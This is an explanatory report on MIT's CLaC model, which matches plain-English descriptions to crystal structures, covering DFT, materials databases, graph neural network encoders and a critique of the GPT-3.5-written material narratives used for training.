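# MIT's AI model linking written descriptions to crystal structures

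## What MIT announced and the background needed to follow it

CLaC (contrastive language-crystal learning) is an AI model that links written descriptions of materials to the three-dimensional arrangement of their atoms. A researcher describes a property or use in plain English, and the model returns crystals that may fit. The peer-reviewed paper appeared in *Nature Communications* on 26 August 2026, according to *MIT model links crystal structures with language to aid materials searches* (Nordqvist, 2026). Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led the work, and MIT publicised it on 18 October, when *Giving AI a “crystal clear” view of the materials world* (Winn, 2026) described the model for general readers.

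The first author is Yang Jeong Park, a former postdoctoral researcher at MIT. His co-authors are Mayank Kumaran, a recent computer engineering graduate of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign; Chia-Wei Hsu, who received a master's degree from MIT in 2026; and Elsa Olivetti and Ju Li, both professors in MIT's Department of Materials Science and Engineering.

The team wanted people to be able to ask a language model for a material and get a sensible answer. This does not yet work well, which Winn blames on the data. Crystal structures are stored in specialised file formats, but language models learn from running text. Researchers have pasted such files into chatbots, but Berkeley Lab's *New MatterChat model helps AI to see the language of science* (2026) compares the result to explaining an engine from its parts list, which names the parts but doesn't show how they fit together. Experimental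 papers also concentrate on a few popular classes of crystal, so a model trained on them is biased towards those classes. Many other structures appear only in computed databases, with no written description.

Park and his colleagues therefore had a language model write the missing paragraphs from materials data. Each of these narratives covers a material's composition, structure, properties, processing and possible uses. The team then trained CLaC on narratives paired with structures.

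### Crystals and what can be calculated about them

A crystal is a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern in all three dimensions. According to Winn, more than 90 percent of the Earth's solid materials are crystalline. The unit cell is the smallest block that contains the pattern, and copies of it stacked side by side form the whole crystal. Six numbers define the cell's shape: the lengths of its three edges, usually a few ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre), and the three angles between them. A full description of the crystal structure also gives the element and position of every atom in the cell. Table salt, for instance, has a cubic cell about 5.6 ångströms on a side, containing four sodium and four chlorine atoms.

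The chemical formula alone leaves most of this out. Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, but diamond is an extremely hard insulator and graphite is a soft conductor. The difference comes entirely from how the atoms are arranged, which is why Li's group wanted the model to include the structure itself and not just a name for it.

Researchers can work out many properties of a crystal without making it. A first-principles calculation takes the positions of the atoms and approximately solves the quantum mechanics of the electrons around them. The teaching text *Density functional theory* describes the approach this way: "The physics is built in, not fitted." The exact equation soon becomes unmanageable because its solution depends on the coordinates of every electron at once. Density functional theory, or DFT, instead uses the density of electrons at each point in space, which depends on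 only three coordinates however many electrons there are. Nearly all the large computed databases use DFT. Its errors are partly systematic, and the Materials Project's *Glossary of Terms* describes a correction that shifts calculated energies according to the elements present. The shift is set from experimental data where there is enough of it, so the published energies depend partly on experiment.

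Such calculations can give a crystal's band gap, the energy an electron must gain before it can move freely through the crystal. Metals have no band gap, while insulators have a large one. In *Bridging Text and Crystal Structures*, Suzuki, Taniai and colleagues (2025) count any band gap below 1.1 electronvolts as narrow. The usual versions of DFT are known to underestimate band gaps. Horton, Huck and colleagues (2025) are addressing this fault with methods that need more computation, as they describe in *Accelerated data-driven materials science with the Materials Project*.

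Stability takes more explaining. The calculation begins with the formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements:

ΔE_f = E − Σ nᵢμᵢ

Here E is the compound's total energy, nᵢ is the amount of element i in it, and μᵢ is the energy of that element by itself. For barium titanate, BaTiO₃, subtracting the energy of one barium, one titanium and three oxygens from E and dividing by five gives a value per atom. A negative result means the compound is more stable than its separate elements. This is a weak test, because the compound could still break up into other compounds.

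The Materials Project's *Phase Diagrams (PDs)* sets out the stricter one. Researchers plot every known phase of a chemical system by composition and formation energy per atom, then draw the tightest convex boundary underneath the points. This boundary is the convex hull, and a material's energy above hull is its height above the boundary. For example, suppose two invented elements, A and X, form the compounds AX, with a formation energy of −1.0 electronvolt per atom, and A₃X, with −0.4. The line from pure A, at zero, to AX passes through −0.5 at the composition of A₃X, so A₃X lies 0.1 electronvolt, or 100 millielectronvolts (meV), per atom above the hull. It would release that much energy by splitting into A and AX, even though its formation energy is negative.

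A material with an energy above hull of zero is calculated to be stable at absolute zero. The Materials Project considers values over 200 meV per atom very large and says such materials may be impossible to make, though it notes that this limit varies a lot with the chemistry. A low value doesn't guarantee that a material can be synthesized.

### The databases

Far fewer materials have been measured than calculated. Berkeley Lab (2026) reports that experimental data are available for fewer than one percent of the compounds in the open scientific literature. Structures are better documented. The Crystallography Open Database, a public-domain collection that includes organic compounds and minerals as well as inorganic compounds, held 535,104 entries in late November 2026.

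The computed collections add calculated properties and include many materials that chemists have not made. The Materials Project, which Berkeley Lab launched in 2011, covers more than 200,000 "real and hypothetical" materials (Berkeley Lab, 2025). The Open Quantum Materials Database has passed one million compounds, according to *Reflections on one million compounds in the open quantum materials database (OQMD)*. Alexandria is larger, with 5.8 million structures. In *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database*, Cavignac, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) place 175,000 of these, about three percent, on the convex hull. DFT calculations predict that the rest are less stable than some competitor, by varying amounts.

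Databases are biased too. Oxygen is by far the most common element in Alexandria, which Cavignac and colleagues attribute partly to oxygen's reactivity and partly to the first computed databases having been built from experimental records full of oxides. DFT also requires a perfectly ordered unit cell, so the Materials Project has to store an ordered substitute for any material whose atoms are randomly distributed over its sites. Descriptions written from database values should expose a model to more than the crystals popular in the literature, but they will not make it unbiased.

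### Encoders and embeddings

Neural networks called encoders make it possible to compare a sentence with a set of atomic positions. An encoder turns its input into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Points that are close together represent similar inputs. If one encoder for text and another for crystal structures use the same space, the phrase "narrow-bandgap material" can land near crystals that have a narrow band gap. Suzuki and colleagues built a model of this kind called CLaSP, which is separate from CLaC but has a similar purpose. Each CLaSP embedding has 768 numbers, none of which a person could interpret on its own.

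Contrastive learning trains the two encoders together, because encoders trained separately would produce similar embeddings for a structure and its description only by chance. It takes matching pairs of structure and text and adjusts the encoders so that the embeddings of a matching pair move together while those of mismatched pairs move apart. Suzuki and colleagues trace the approach to CLIP, a model that did the same for images and their captions.

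MIT's article can mislead on this point. In the text that appears in Life Science Network's *Giving AI a “crystal clear” view of the materials world* (2026), the researchers "trained a language model to create textual descriptions of crystal structures" by contrastive learning. Taken literally, this means contrastive learning was used to write the descriptions. But they must have been written before the alignment, because contrastive learning needs them as input and produces a pair of encoders that output numbers, not prose. The article implies the same order a paragraph later, where the team compares a version of the model trained on AI-generated descriptions with one trained on text from papers. Nordqvist treats the writing and the alignment as separate steps.

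The distinction between the two steps matters for judging the model because they fail in different ways. If a narrative includes a use that the crystal does not have, the mistake came from the writing or the database values behind it, and contrastive training will align the structure with the false sentence just as it would with a true one.

### Prediction, retrieval and generation

News reports on AI and materials often run together three jobs that call for different evidence.

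Prediction starts from a known structure and estimates a property, such as its band gap. The usual method is to train a network on thousands of first-principles results, then use it to estimate new ones with far less computation. Cavignac and colleagues used such a network to estimate distance from the hull. They then checked about 142,000 of the structures it rated most promising with DFT and found that 98.2 percent were within 100 meV per atom of the hull, compared with 36.2 percent of a random sample from a comparable pool. Predictors can be very good, but Suzuki and colleagues point out that each one is limited to particular properties that researchers can simulate in bulk.

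Retrieval takes a request and returns existing database entries, ranked by how well they match. Materials scientists have long done something similar called screening, in which they filter a database by numerical criteria. Horton and colleagues describe a screen of 3,600 oxides that led chemists to make Ba₂BiTaO₆, a promising transparent conductor. But a filter can only find materials whose values for the property are in the database, and many values are missing. Of the 178,627 materials that Horton and colleagues count in the Materials Project, 12,128 have calculated elastic constants and 3,292 have piezoelectric ones. Retrieval by language can search the rest too, since every structure can have an embedding whether or not anyone has calculated the property in question. However, its results are based on resemblance to the request rather than on a calculated value.

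Generative models produce compositions or structures that need not be in any database. *MatterGen* (2023), a well-known example, is a diffusion model that builds a crystal by refining the types and positions of its atoms together over many steps. Its developers can steer it towards a chosen chemistry, symmetry or band gap. Generated crystals need extensive checking. For the Alexandria database, Cavignac and colleagues generated 119 million candidates, screened them with predictors and DFT, and added 1.3 million to the database, 74,000 of them stable. MIT has generative projects too. In August, *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* (Winn, 2026) described CrysVCD, an addition to generative models meant to keep their designs stable and practical. Li also took part in that work.

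The demonstrations in MIT's article on CLaC show the model finding known materials, though some of the article's language suggests generating new ones. It opens with a scientist ordering a "perfectly designed crystal" as one orders dinner, and later mentions "better material designs". In one demonstration, the researchers gave the model a query describing a property, and it identified crystals with that property, beating a baseline. In another, they asked for battery electrolytes, and the "top results" included materials that others had "independently identified" as promising. "Top results" implies a ranked list, and a material that others have already identified is not a new invention. Nordqvist also describes the work as finding and representing materials in databases, and calls the battery result "evidence of useful retrieval".

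A search can retrieve only structures already entered in a database. But computed databases hold many structures that no laboratory has produced, so a search can still find a new material.

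## How a crystal structure is turned into numbers

A crystal encoder has to produce embeddings of the same length whether the unit cell holds two atoms or two hundred. According to Winn, most AI models that design crystals treat them as three-dimensional graphs, in which atoms are nodes and edges join neighbouring atoms. MIT's announcement doesn't describe CLaC's encoder in detail. But *MatBind* (Yang, Chandran and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 preprint by the five people who developed CLaC as work connecting crystal graphs with text, so CLaC very probably starts from a graph too.

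### From the file to the graph

The usual starting point is a crystallographic information file (CIF), a text format from the International Union of Crystallography. According to *Materials Generation in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a CIF records the unit cell, the atomic positions, the symmetry operations and the space group, a label for the crystal's full set of symmetries. The positions are given as fractions of the cell's edges. A file for table salt needs to list only one sodium atom, at the corner of the cell, and one chlorine atom, at its centre, because the symmetry operations generate the other six atoms in the cell.

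Once a program has filled the cell, it looks for each atom's neighbours, many of which lie in adjacent cells. If ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ are the cell's three edges written as vectors, an atom at position p has copies at

p + k₁ℓ₁ + k₂ℓ₂ + k₃ℓ₃

for all whole numbers k₁, k₂ and k₃, including negative ones. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Periodic Graph Transformers for Crystal Material Property Prediction*, set out the common rule for drawing edges. Choose a cutoff radius, then draw an edge to atom i from every copy of atom j that lies within that radius. One node stands for an atom and all its copies, so two nodes can have several edges between them.

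Salt's cubic cell measures 5.64 ångströms (Å) along each edge. A sodium atom's nearest chlorines are half an edge away, at 2.82 Å, and its nearest sodiums are half a face diagonal away, at 3.99 Å. For the sodium at the corner of the cell, the graph looks like this:

| Neighbours | Number | Distance | Edges in the eight-atom graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 6 | 2.82 Å | Two to each of three chlorine nodes |
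| Sodium | 12 | 3.99 Å | Four to each of three sodium nodes |
| Chlorine | 8 | 4.88 Å | Eight to the remaining chlorine node |

A cutoff of 4.5 Å includes the first two rows, or 18 neighbours. Only six of them (three chlorines and three sodiums) are among the atoms listed for the cell. The other twelve are copies in adjacent cells, and a program that searched only within the cell would miss them.

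The nodes and edges also need their own numbers. *Crystal Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for an Accurate and Interpretable Prediction* (Xie and Grossman, 2017) presents an influential early design developed at MIT, the crystal graph convolutional neural network, or CGCNN. It describes each atom by up to nine properties of its element, such as its group and period in the periodic table, electronegativity and covalent radius. Each property has a row of slots, with a 1 in the slot that applies and 0 in the rest. If only group and period are used, there are 18 slots for the group followed by nine for the period. Sodium, in group 1 and period 3, has a 1 in slots 1 and 21, and chlorine, in group 17 and the same period, has a 1 in slots 17 and 21.

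CGCNN treats distance the same way, with ten equal bins between 0.7 and 5.2 Å. Salt's sodium–chlorine distance falls in the fifth bin and its sodium–sodium distance in the eighth. Bins are crude, since distances of 2.82 and 2.84 Å get the same numbers. Many later models instead use a row of overlapping bell curves and record each curve's height at the given distance, so a small change in distance makes a small change in the numbers.

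### Message passing and pooling

At this stage an atom's numbers describe only its element. A sodium atom in salt has the same list as a sodium atom in any other compound. Message passing adds the surroundings. In each round every atom collects a message along each of its edges and updates its list:

vᵢ′ = U(vᵢ, Σ M(vᵢ, vⱼ, uᵢⱼ))

Here vᵢ is the atom's current list, vⱼ is a neighbour's list and uᵢⱼ holds the numbers for the distance between them. The sum runs over all the edges at atom i. M computes a message and U makes the update, both with weights that are set in training. In CGCNN the rule is

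vᵢ′ = vᵢ + Σ σ(zW_f + b_f) ⊙ g(zW_s + b_s)

where z is vᵢ, vⱼ and uᵢⱼ joined end to end, and the W and b terms are the trained weights, which are the same for every atom in every crystal. The g part is the content of the message. The σ part produces numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the message entry by entry (the ⊙ sign), so a weak or distant contact can count for less than a strong bond. This gate turned out to matter a great deal. Xie and Grossman first tried a rule that weighted all neighbours alike, and its predicted formation energies were off by an average of 0.108 electronvolts per atom on crystals held back from training. With the gate the error fell to 0.039.

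After the last round, a pooling step combines the atoms into one list for the whole crystal. CGCNN takes the average over the N atoms in the cell:

v_c = (1/N) Σ vᵢ

A round on salt can be done by hand if the lists are short and the rule is simple. Let sodium start as (1, 0) and chlorine as (0, 1). Suppose the message is just the neighbour's list, multiplied by a gate of 0.5 at 2.82 Å and 0.1 at 3.99 Å. (Both gates are invented; a real network would learn them.) Then:

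- Sodium becomes (1, 0) + 6 × 0.5 × (0, 1) + 12 × 0.1 × (1, 0) = (2.2, 3).
- Chlorine becomes (0, 1) + 6 × 0.5 × (1, 0) + 12 × 0.1 × (0, 1) = (3, 2.2).
- The average over four sodiums and four chlorines is (2.6, 2.6).

Sodium's list now reflects the six chlorines and twelve sodiums around it. A second round would bring in atoms two edges away, because each neighbour's list would already reflect its own neighbours. In a similar example that uses only nearest neighbours, Xie and Grossman show that one round and an average are enough to tell salt from a form of potassium chloride in which each atom has eight neighbours instead of six.

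The average in the last line makes cells of different sizes comparable, but it also dilutes each atom's contribution in a large cell. A single impurity atom in a cell of 200 contributes half a percent of the total, plus any changes it causes in the lists of nearby atoms.

### Rotations and equivalent cells

The same crystal, such as salt, can appear in a database in many forms. One entry may rotate the cell, another may place the origin on a chlorine atom instead of a sodium atom, and a third may use a cell twice as long. If these entries had different embeddings, a search could rank one near the top and another far down the list.

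*A Survey of Geometric Graph Neural Networks* (2024) sets three conditions for a crystal model. Its output must not change when the whole crystal is rotated, reflected or moved, when the atoms shift together relative to the cell boundaries, or when a different cell describes the same crystal. Yan and colleagues write the first condition as

f(A, P, L) = f(A, QP + b, QL)

where A holds the atoms' properties, P their positions and L the cell's edges, Q is any rotation or reflection, and b is any shift.

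A graph built from distances meets this condition because rotating a crystal doesn't change the distances in it. The salt example also shows why the choice of cell doesn't affect the average. Salt has a smaller cell with just one sodium and one chlorine, and each atom in it still has 18 neighbours, so the average is again (2.6, 2.6). Adding up the atoms' numbers without dividing would give (5.2, 5.2) for the small cell and (20.8, 20.8) for the cubic one.

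These conditions are easy to break by accident. Many models, including CGCNN in practice, join each atom to its 12 nearest neighbours instead of using a cutoff. In salt, this joins a sodium atom to six chlorines and six of the twelve sodiums at 3.99 Å, but distance doesn't determine which six. The choice doesn't affect a network that uses only distances, because all twelve sodiums are equivalent. But Yan and colleagues point out that when atoms of different elements lie at the same distance, the graph can depend on which ones the program picks. One fix is to include the whole shell that contains the twelfth neighbour, which in salt brings the number back to 18.

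Quartz comes in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images, with identical distances between atoms, so an encoder that ignores reflections gives both the same embedding. That is right for their energy and band gap, which are equal, but the embedding doesn't capture that they rotate polarised light in opposite directions.

### What distances leave out

If an atom has four neighbours at the same distance, they could sit at the corners of a square or of a tetrahedron. A graph with only those four edges is the same in both cases. A longer cutoff often distinguishes them by including the distances between the neighbours, which differ in the two arrangements. *Incompleteness of graph neural networks for points clouds in three dimensions* (Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti, 2022) shows that a distance-only network can learn the angles of a triangle this way, because the three side lengths determine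 them.

The same paper proves that this doesn't always work. It gives pairs of different structures, some of them periodic in all three dimensions, that a distance-only network cannot tell apart at any cutoff or after any number of rounds. In each pair, an atom's distances to two atoms of the same kind are swapped between one structure and the other, so each atom keeps the same unordered list of distances and its messages add up to the same total. Such exact matches are special cases, but a network whose output varies smoothly must also give nearly equal answers for structures close to them. Angles distinguish every pair in this family.

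*Atomistic Line Graph Neural Network for Improved Materials Property Predictions* (Choudhary and DeCost, 2021) introduces ALIGNN, which adds those angles by building a second graph on top of the first. The second graph's nodes are the bonds, and each edge joins two bonds that share an atom and records the angle between them. In each layer, messages pass first between bonds and then between atoms, so information about angles ends up in the atoms' lists. Around a sodium atom in salt, the six bonds to chlorine form 15 pairs, twelve at 90 degrees and three at 180. With all 18 neighbours there are 153 pairs, which is why using angles takes a lot of computation.

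To measure how much the angles helped, Choudhary and DeCost trained versions of the network with and without the angle layers on the same formation energies. The error levelled off at 44 meV per atom without them and 34 meV with them. A network with two angle layers and two ordinary ones did as well as the best version and took about twice as much computation as a network without angles. In *ALIGNN 2.0*, Lee, Campbell and colleagues (2026) report that CGCNN did not come first on any of the 30 property-prediction tasks in their comparison, and they take this as a sign of how much angles matter. Choudhary and DeCost's 2021 test is better evidence, because CGCNN and ALIGNN differ in more than their use of angles.

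Lee and colleagues also compared ways of drawing the edges. A wide nearest-neighbour graph reaching out to 8 Å gave more accurate property predictions than a fixed-radius graph. But its set of neighbours for each atom changes abruptly as atoms move, which ruins simulations of atomic motion. This hardly matters when searching stored structures, because their atoms don't move.

Distances and angles within a cutoff describe an atom's surroundings, but they capture the size and shape of the repeating cell only indirectly, if at all. *Representations of Materials for Machine Learning* (2023), a review, notes that graph models can struggle with lattice parameters. *Dual-Level Atomic and Coordination Geometry Learning for Crystal Property Prediction* (2026) still lists poor handling of periodicity among the main faults of current networks, and *PRISM* (2025) makes a similar criticism of how they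 handle correlations over long distances. Unlike the review, these two papers introduce rival designs, so they have a reason to stress the fault. Yan and colleagues propose adding six edges from each atom to its own copies in nearby cells, which together fix the cell's shape. In salt's cubic cell, three of these edges would measure 5.64 Å and three 7.98 Å, a combination that only right angles give.

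### Two working encoders

CLaSP, the text-and-crystal model described earlier, uses a CGCNN. Suzuki and colleagues replaced the layer that normally outputs a property with one that outputs the 768-number embedding. They trained the encoder from scratch using only the text paired with each structure, with no property values. They chose CGCNN because it is simple, well known and fast. Speed was important because they had more than 400,000 structures to process, averaging about 190 atoms each, even after dropping every structure with over 500 atomic sites. However, CGCNN does not use angles. It is hard to say how much this hurts a text search, since the tests above measure property prediction, and a search can succeed without an accurate formation energy.

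MatBind links crystal structures to text, X-ray diffraction patterns and densities of electronic states. Its crystal encoder connects neighbouring atoms within a cutoff radius, describes each distance between them with 41 bell-curve values, runs six rounds of message passing and outputs 128 numbers. The encoder has only about 488,000 trained weights, compared with 109 million in the text encoder, but Yang and colleagues still get good retrieval results when they use it to match structures with descriptions.

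The crystal encoder captures symmetry poorly. Yang and colleagues froze the trained encoders and fitted a linear classifier to their outputs to predict which of the seven crystal systems (cubic, hexagonal and so on) a material belongs to. The classifier was highly accurate with the text embeddings, as expected when the descriptions name the crystal system. With the crystal embeddings it did better than the one-in-seven rate of guessing but much worse than with text, although the structure completely determines the crystal system.

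Yang and colleagues attribute this weakness to the narrow crystal embedding, which has 128 numbers, while the text encoder has 768 before its final projection. That may be right, but their ablation experiments vary the kinds of training data, not the width of the encoder. The graph could also contribute, since it doesn't explicitly record the cell's shape. If so, a wider embedding, such as CLaSP's, would not fully solve the problem. The weakness could matter in a search because a crystal's symmetry determines, for example, whether it can be piezoelectric.

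### Giving a language model the file instead

A CIF is already text, but one reason to use a graph instead is that language models struggle to capture geometry from text. Alampara, Miret and Jablonka (2024), in *MatText*, tested language models on nine ways of writing materials as text and found this problem in all nine. Molecules have a standard notation, called SMILES, that writes their bonds as a line of characters, but *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) finds that no natural equivalent has emerged for materials.

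A CIF is difficult for a language model to interpret because it contains the crystal's geometry but not the connections between atoms. The model has to work out from the coordinates which atoms are neighbours, including those across the cell boundary, whereas a graph-building program does this before an encoder starts. The file's text also changes if someone reorders the atoms or moves the origin, even though the crystal is the same.

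In *MOFjson*, Yong, Hart and Schwaller (2026) tested how missing connections affect a model's answers. They used metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal clusters, and listed every bond with a label for the cell where it ends. In salt, for example, the corner sodium's bond to the left would be labelled (−1, 0, 0), because it ends one cell back along the first edge. They then asked for the smallest number of connections between a building block and its nearest periodic copy. Two of the four models tested, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 95 to 100 percent with the labels and 18 to 47 percent with a CIF or other existing formats. When the researchers set all the labels to zero and changed nothing else in the format, Gemini's score fell from 100 to 12.7 percent. However, the open-weight model Apertus did worse on this question with the new format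 than with the old ones. All the models ran without their extended reasoning mode, which may have lowered the scores on plain CIFs.

Editing structures is also hard for language models. *AtomWorld* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave models a CIF and an instruction, such as swapping two atoms or rotating a group of atoms about an axis. In the May 2026 version, Claude Opus 4.6 was generally the best, and the models handled simple changes well, but success on rotations stayed below 12 percent. Letting one model, DeepSeek, write code with a crystallography library raised its rotation score only from 6.8 to 18 percent. Newer models may do better. Lv and colleagues point out that the text loses nothing, but the model must rebuild the spatial relations from it. A graph encoder starts with the spatial relations but discards some details in the file, such as handedness.

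### Disordered and amorphous solids

Everything so far assumes that each site in the cell holds one known atom. In many real materials, two elements share a site at random or some sites are empty. This disorder is common in materials that conduct ions, because a moving ion needs an empty site to move into. MatBind's encoder can handle shared sites by blending the elements' numbers in proportion, so a site that is 70 percent sodium and 30 percent potassium has 0.7 in sodium's slot and 0.3 in potassium's. The blend doesn't record the arrangement, so a crystal in which the two elements alternate would get the same numbers as one in which they cluster. Yang and colleagues also trained on the Materials Project's ordered structures, so the training data can have included few blended sites.

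A glass poses a more basic problem because it has no unit cell. Researchers can simulate a box of several hundred atoms and treat it as one very large cell, but two boxes of the same glass will have their atoms in different places and so get somewhat different embeddings. The box might also exceed a size limit like the one in CLaSP. A search of crystal structures would miss LiPON, a glassy lithium conductor used as the electrolyte in thin-film batteries.

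## How the written descriptions are made

Contrastive training needs a text for every crystal, but most crystals in the databases have none. Yang Jeong Park and Ju Li, who helped build CLaC, had already worked on this problem. In *1.5 million materials narratives generated by chatbots*, Park, Jerng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, to turn rows of database values into English paragraphs.

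CLaC may have learned from different narratives than those described in the 2024 paper. Its narratives cover processing and, according to Winn, draw on experimental papers as well as computed databases, while the 2024 method used only databases and included no questions about processing. The 2024 paper still records in detail how the group makes such texts, and Park and colleagues list joint learning of language and crystals as the first suggested use for the texts.

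### The bias in the literature

Park and colleagues searched the abstracts of 284,815 condensed-matter papers for mentions of each chemical element. They counted elements rather than compounds because the number of possible compounds is unmanageable for materials with three or more elements. Oxides dominated the abstracts, and familiar metals such as iron and copper came up often. The team made the same count for three computed databases: the Materials Project, the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD) and JARVIS, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs. Apart from the noble gases, the elements appeared much more evenly in the databases than in the abstracts.

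The count is rough because some element symbols, such as In and As, are also English words, and the paper doesn't explain how the search separated the two. The count probably also understates the bias, since a thousand abstracts that mention iron could cover a thousand different iron compounds or the same five.

Even coverage also has a drawback. Researchers can run a calculation on almost any combination of elements, including ones that would never form a compound, so a balanced set of narratives will describe many unstable materials. *A RESTful API for exchanging Materials Data in the AFLOWLIB.org consortium* (2014), a guide to the computed database AFLOW, gives a sample entry for Ag₂CoMn, a compound of silver, cobalt and manganese. Its formation enthalpy, which at zero pressure is the same as the formation energy, is +0.378 electronvolts (eV) per atom, so it is less stable than the three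 separate metals.

Chatbots reproduce the literature's bias. In the preprint of *1.5 million materials narratives generated by chatbots*, Park, Jerng and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT kept suggesting the same few families of battery electrolyte.

### Building the table of properties

The published dataset covers 1,453,493 materials: 851,300 from OQMD, 420,135 from AFLOW, 126,335 from the Materials Project and 55,723 from JARVIS. For each material, the team compiled a row of properties that it had chosen by judgement. These included numbers, such as the band gap, categories, such as the crystal system, and true-or-false labels, such as whether the material is stable.

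The databases record different properties, and none supplied all twelve property columns listed in the preprint by Park and colleagues. The Materials Project supplied ten, OQMD supplied only the total energy and the formation energy, and two columns came only from AFLOW. The preprint also used 431,778 entries from the Crystallography Open Database, which had structures but no properties. The published version omits those entries and uses more from OQMD instead.

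GPT-3.5 received the space group, density and cell volume, but none of the twelve columns contained atomic coordinates, bond lengths or lists of neighbours.

### Filling in the missing values

Park and colleagues filled gaps in the data with predictions, because a row with only two energies would give a language model little to write about. They trained graph networks, adapted from ALIGNN, on the databases that included a given property, then applied them to structures from the databases that lacked it.

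To decide which predictions were good enough, they compared two averages:

MAD = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ȳ|

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

Here yᵢ is the stored value for material i, ȳ is the average over all n materials, and ŷᵢ is the network's prediction. The mean absolute deviation, MAD, is the typical error of someone who ignores the structure and always guesses the average. The mean absolute error, MAE, is the typical error of the network. Dividing MAD by MAE gives a ratio of 1 for a network that does no better than guessing the average, and a higher ratio for a better one. Park and colleagues dropped any property with a ratio of 4 or less. These six passed:

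| Property | MAD | MAE | MAD ÷ MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthalpy per atom | 1.732 eV | 0.0307 eV | 56.4 |
| Scintillation attenuation length | 0.8242 cm | 0.0186 cm | 44.4 |
| Total energy per atom | 1.642 eV | 0.0631 eV | 26.0 |
| Formation energy per atom | 0.6634 eV | 0.0451 eV | 14.7 |
| Band gap | 1.233 eV | 0.2484 eV | 4.96 |
| Energy above hull | 0.2055 eV | 0.0501 eV | 4.10 |

The two weakest predictions, band gap and energy above hull, are also the ones that matter most to someone choosing a material. The ratio is 4.96 for band gap (1.233 ÷ 0.2484) and 4.10 for energy above hull (0.2055 ÷ 0.0501), which is just over the limit of 4. In the preprint, Park and colleagues call a prediction significant if its ratio is at least 5, and explain that they kept a few properties slightly below that. The published paper mentions only the limit of 4.

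An average error of 0.25 eV in the band gap can change the wording of a description. A material with a true gap of 1.0 eV counts as narrow-gap under the 1.1 eV limit that Suzuki and colleagues use, but it would not if its gap were predicted to be 1.25 eV. A crystal with a gap of 2.35 eV starts to absorb light in the green. An error of 0.25 eV would move that starting point to the orange-yellow or the blue, which matters for a solar cell or a light sensor. A network can also assign a small gap to a metal, and GPT-3.5 would then describe the metal as a semiconductor.

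The average error for energy above hull is 50 meV per atom. A stable crystal could be assigned a value of 50 meV and described as unstable, while one 60 meV above the hull could be described as almost stable. This error is large compared with the 100 meV that Cavignac and colleagues used to judge their candidates.

The ratio is a flawed filter because it depends on how widely a property varies. The network for total energy makes larger errors than the one for energy above hull (63 meV against 50), yet its ratio is six times as high because total energies vary by several electronvolts between materials. An error of 63 meV is small compared with that variation but serious for judging stability, which depends on small differences between energies.

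Most of the band gaps in the dataset are probably predicted values. In the preprint, only the Materials Project and JARVIS supplied band gaps and energies above hull. Together they account for 182,058 of the published materials, or one in eight. If the published version used the same columns, a network predicted both values for the other seven-eighths. The errors on those materials may be larger than the table suggests, because a network trained on one database is less reliable on kinds of structures that the database doesn't contain.

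### The two prompts

Once the row was complete, GPT-3.5 wrote the narrative in two steps. The first prompt contained the row as a list of named values, with instructions to describe the material, leave nothing out, give every number with its unit, and "include brief explanations or qualitative meanings for each property". The second prompt contained the resulting description and the instruction "Provide possible application areas for this material and explain the rationale behind them."

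Park and colleagues chose this order, with properties before possible uses, because papers on new materials tend to follow it. The narratives average 788.6 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), or about 1.15 billion tokens for the whole set. The longest has 1,585 tokens, so every narrative fits within the 2,048 that many language models of the time could process at once.

Park (2024), who released the descriptions as *GPT synthesized narratives for materials science*, explains that the team based them on each material's properties to minimise hallucination, in which a chatbot makes things up. A test in the 2024 paper supports supplying the numbers. When Park and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to predict properties itself, its average error on formation energy was 1.897 eV per atom, about twice the error of always guessing the average. Its error on band gaps was 1.309 eV, only slightly better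 than the 1.35 eV from guessing the average.

The wording of the prompts caused problems, however. The first prompt presented the row as properties "stored in the database" without marking which values were predicted. GPT-3.5 therefore could not tell readers which numbers were estimates, and it copied them to as many as six decimal places. The request for a "qualitative meaning" encouraged it to interpret every number, including those with no useful interpretation. The second prompt assumed that every material has applications, though a compound like Ag₂CoMn may have none.

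### One narrative in detail

The preprint includes ten narratives in full. The first describes SbSBr₃F₆, a compound of antimony, sulphur, bromine and fluorine. Most of the faults in this narrative can be traced to a particular step of the pipeline.

GPT-3.5 described the compound, which lies 0.122655 eV per atom above the hull, as "stable but not perfectly stable" and, a few sentences later, as "currently unstable". The first phrase very likely comes from GPT-3.5's interpretation of the number, and the second from the true-or-false stability label, which is correct because the compound lies above the hull. Text from this narrative would therefore give a text encoder conflicting evidence about the compound's stability.

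GPT-3.5 also wrote that an enthalpy of −3.62 eV per atom indicated "potential use in energy storage", and proposed the compound as a battery electrode. *A RESTful API for exchanging Materials Data in the AFLOWLIB.org consortium* defines this enthalpy as H = E + PV, where E is the total energy, P the pressure and V the volume. At zero pressure, H is the total energy, whose size depends mostly on which elements are present and where the software sets its zero. Ag₂CoMn has an even more negative enthalpy, −5.10 eV per atom, but is less stable than its own elements. The row didn't include the energy difference between the electrodes' charged and discharged states, which determines a battery's voltage, or the number of ions the electrodes can take in, which determines its capacity.

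In the same narrative, GPT-3.5 gives the total energy as −1.79 eV per atom, about half the enthalpy, without noting the discrepancy. The two should be equal at zero pressure, but they differ because the databases use different calculation settings, so their energies are measured relative to different zero points.

Another suggested use, radiation detection, is based on the "scintillation attenuation length" of 3.49 centimetres. A scintillator is a material that gives off a flash of light when radiation strikes it. The attenuation length measures how far radiation gets into a material before most of it is absorbed. This is useful to know about a scintillator, but it doesn't show that a material is a scintillator, because lead also absorbs radiation. *AFLOW Database Entries*, a guide to the database's fields, lists this length as mandatory, so it isn't given only for likely scintillators. The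 pipeline then carried it over to the other databases. Radiation detection or scintillators appear as a proposed use in seven of the ten printed narratives, including the one for Ni₂Mo, which is a metal and could not work as a scintillator.

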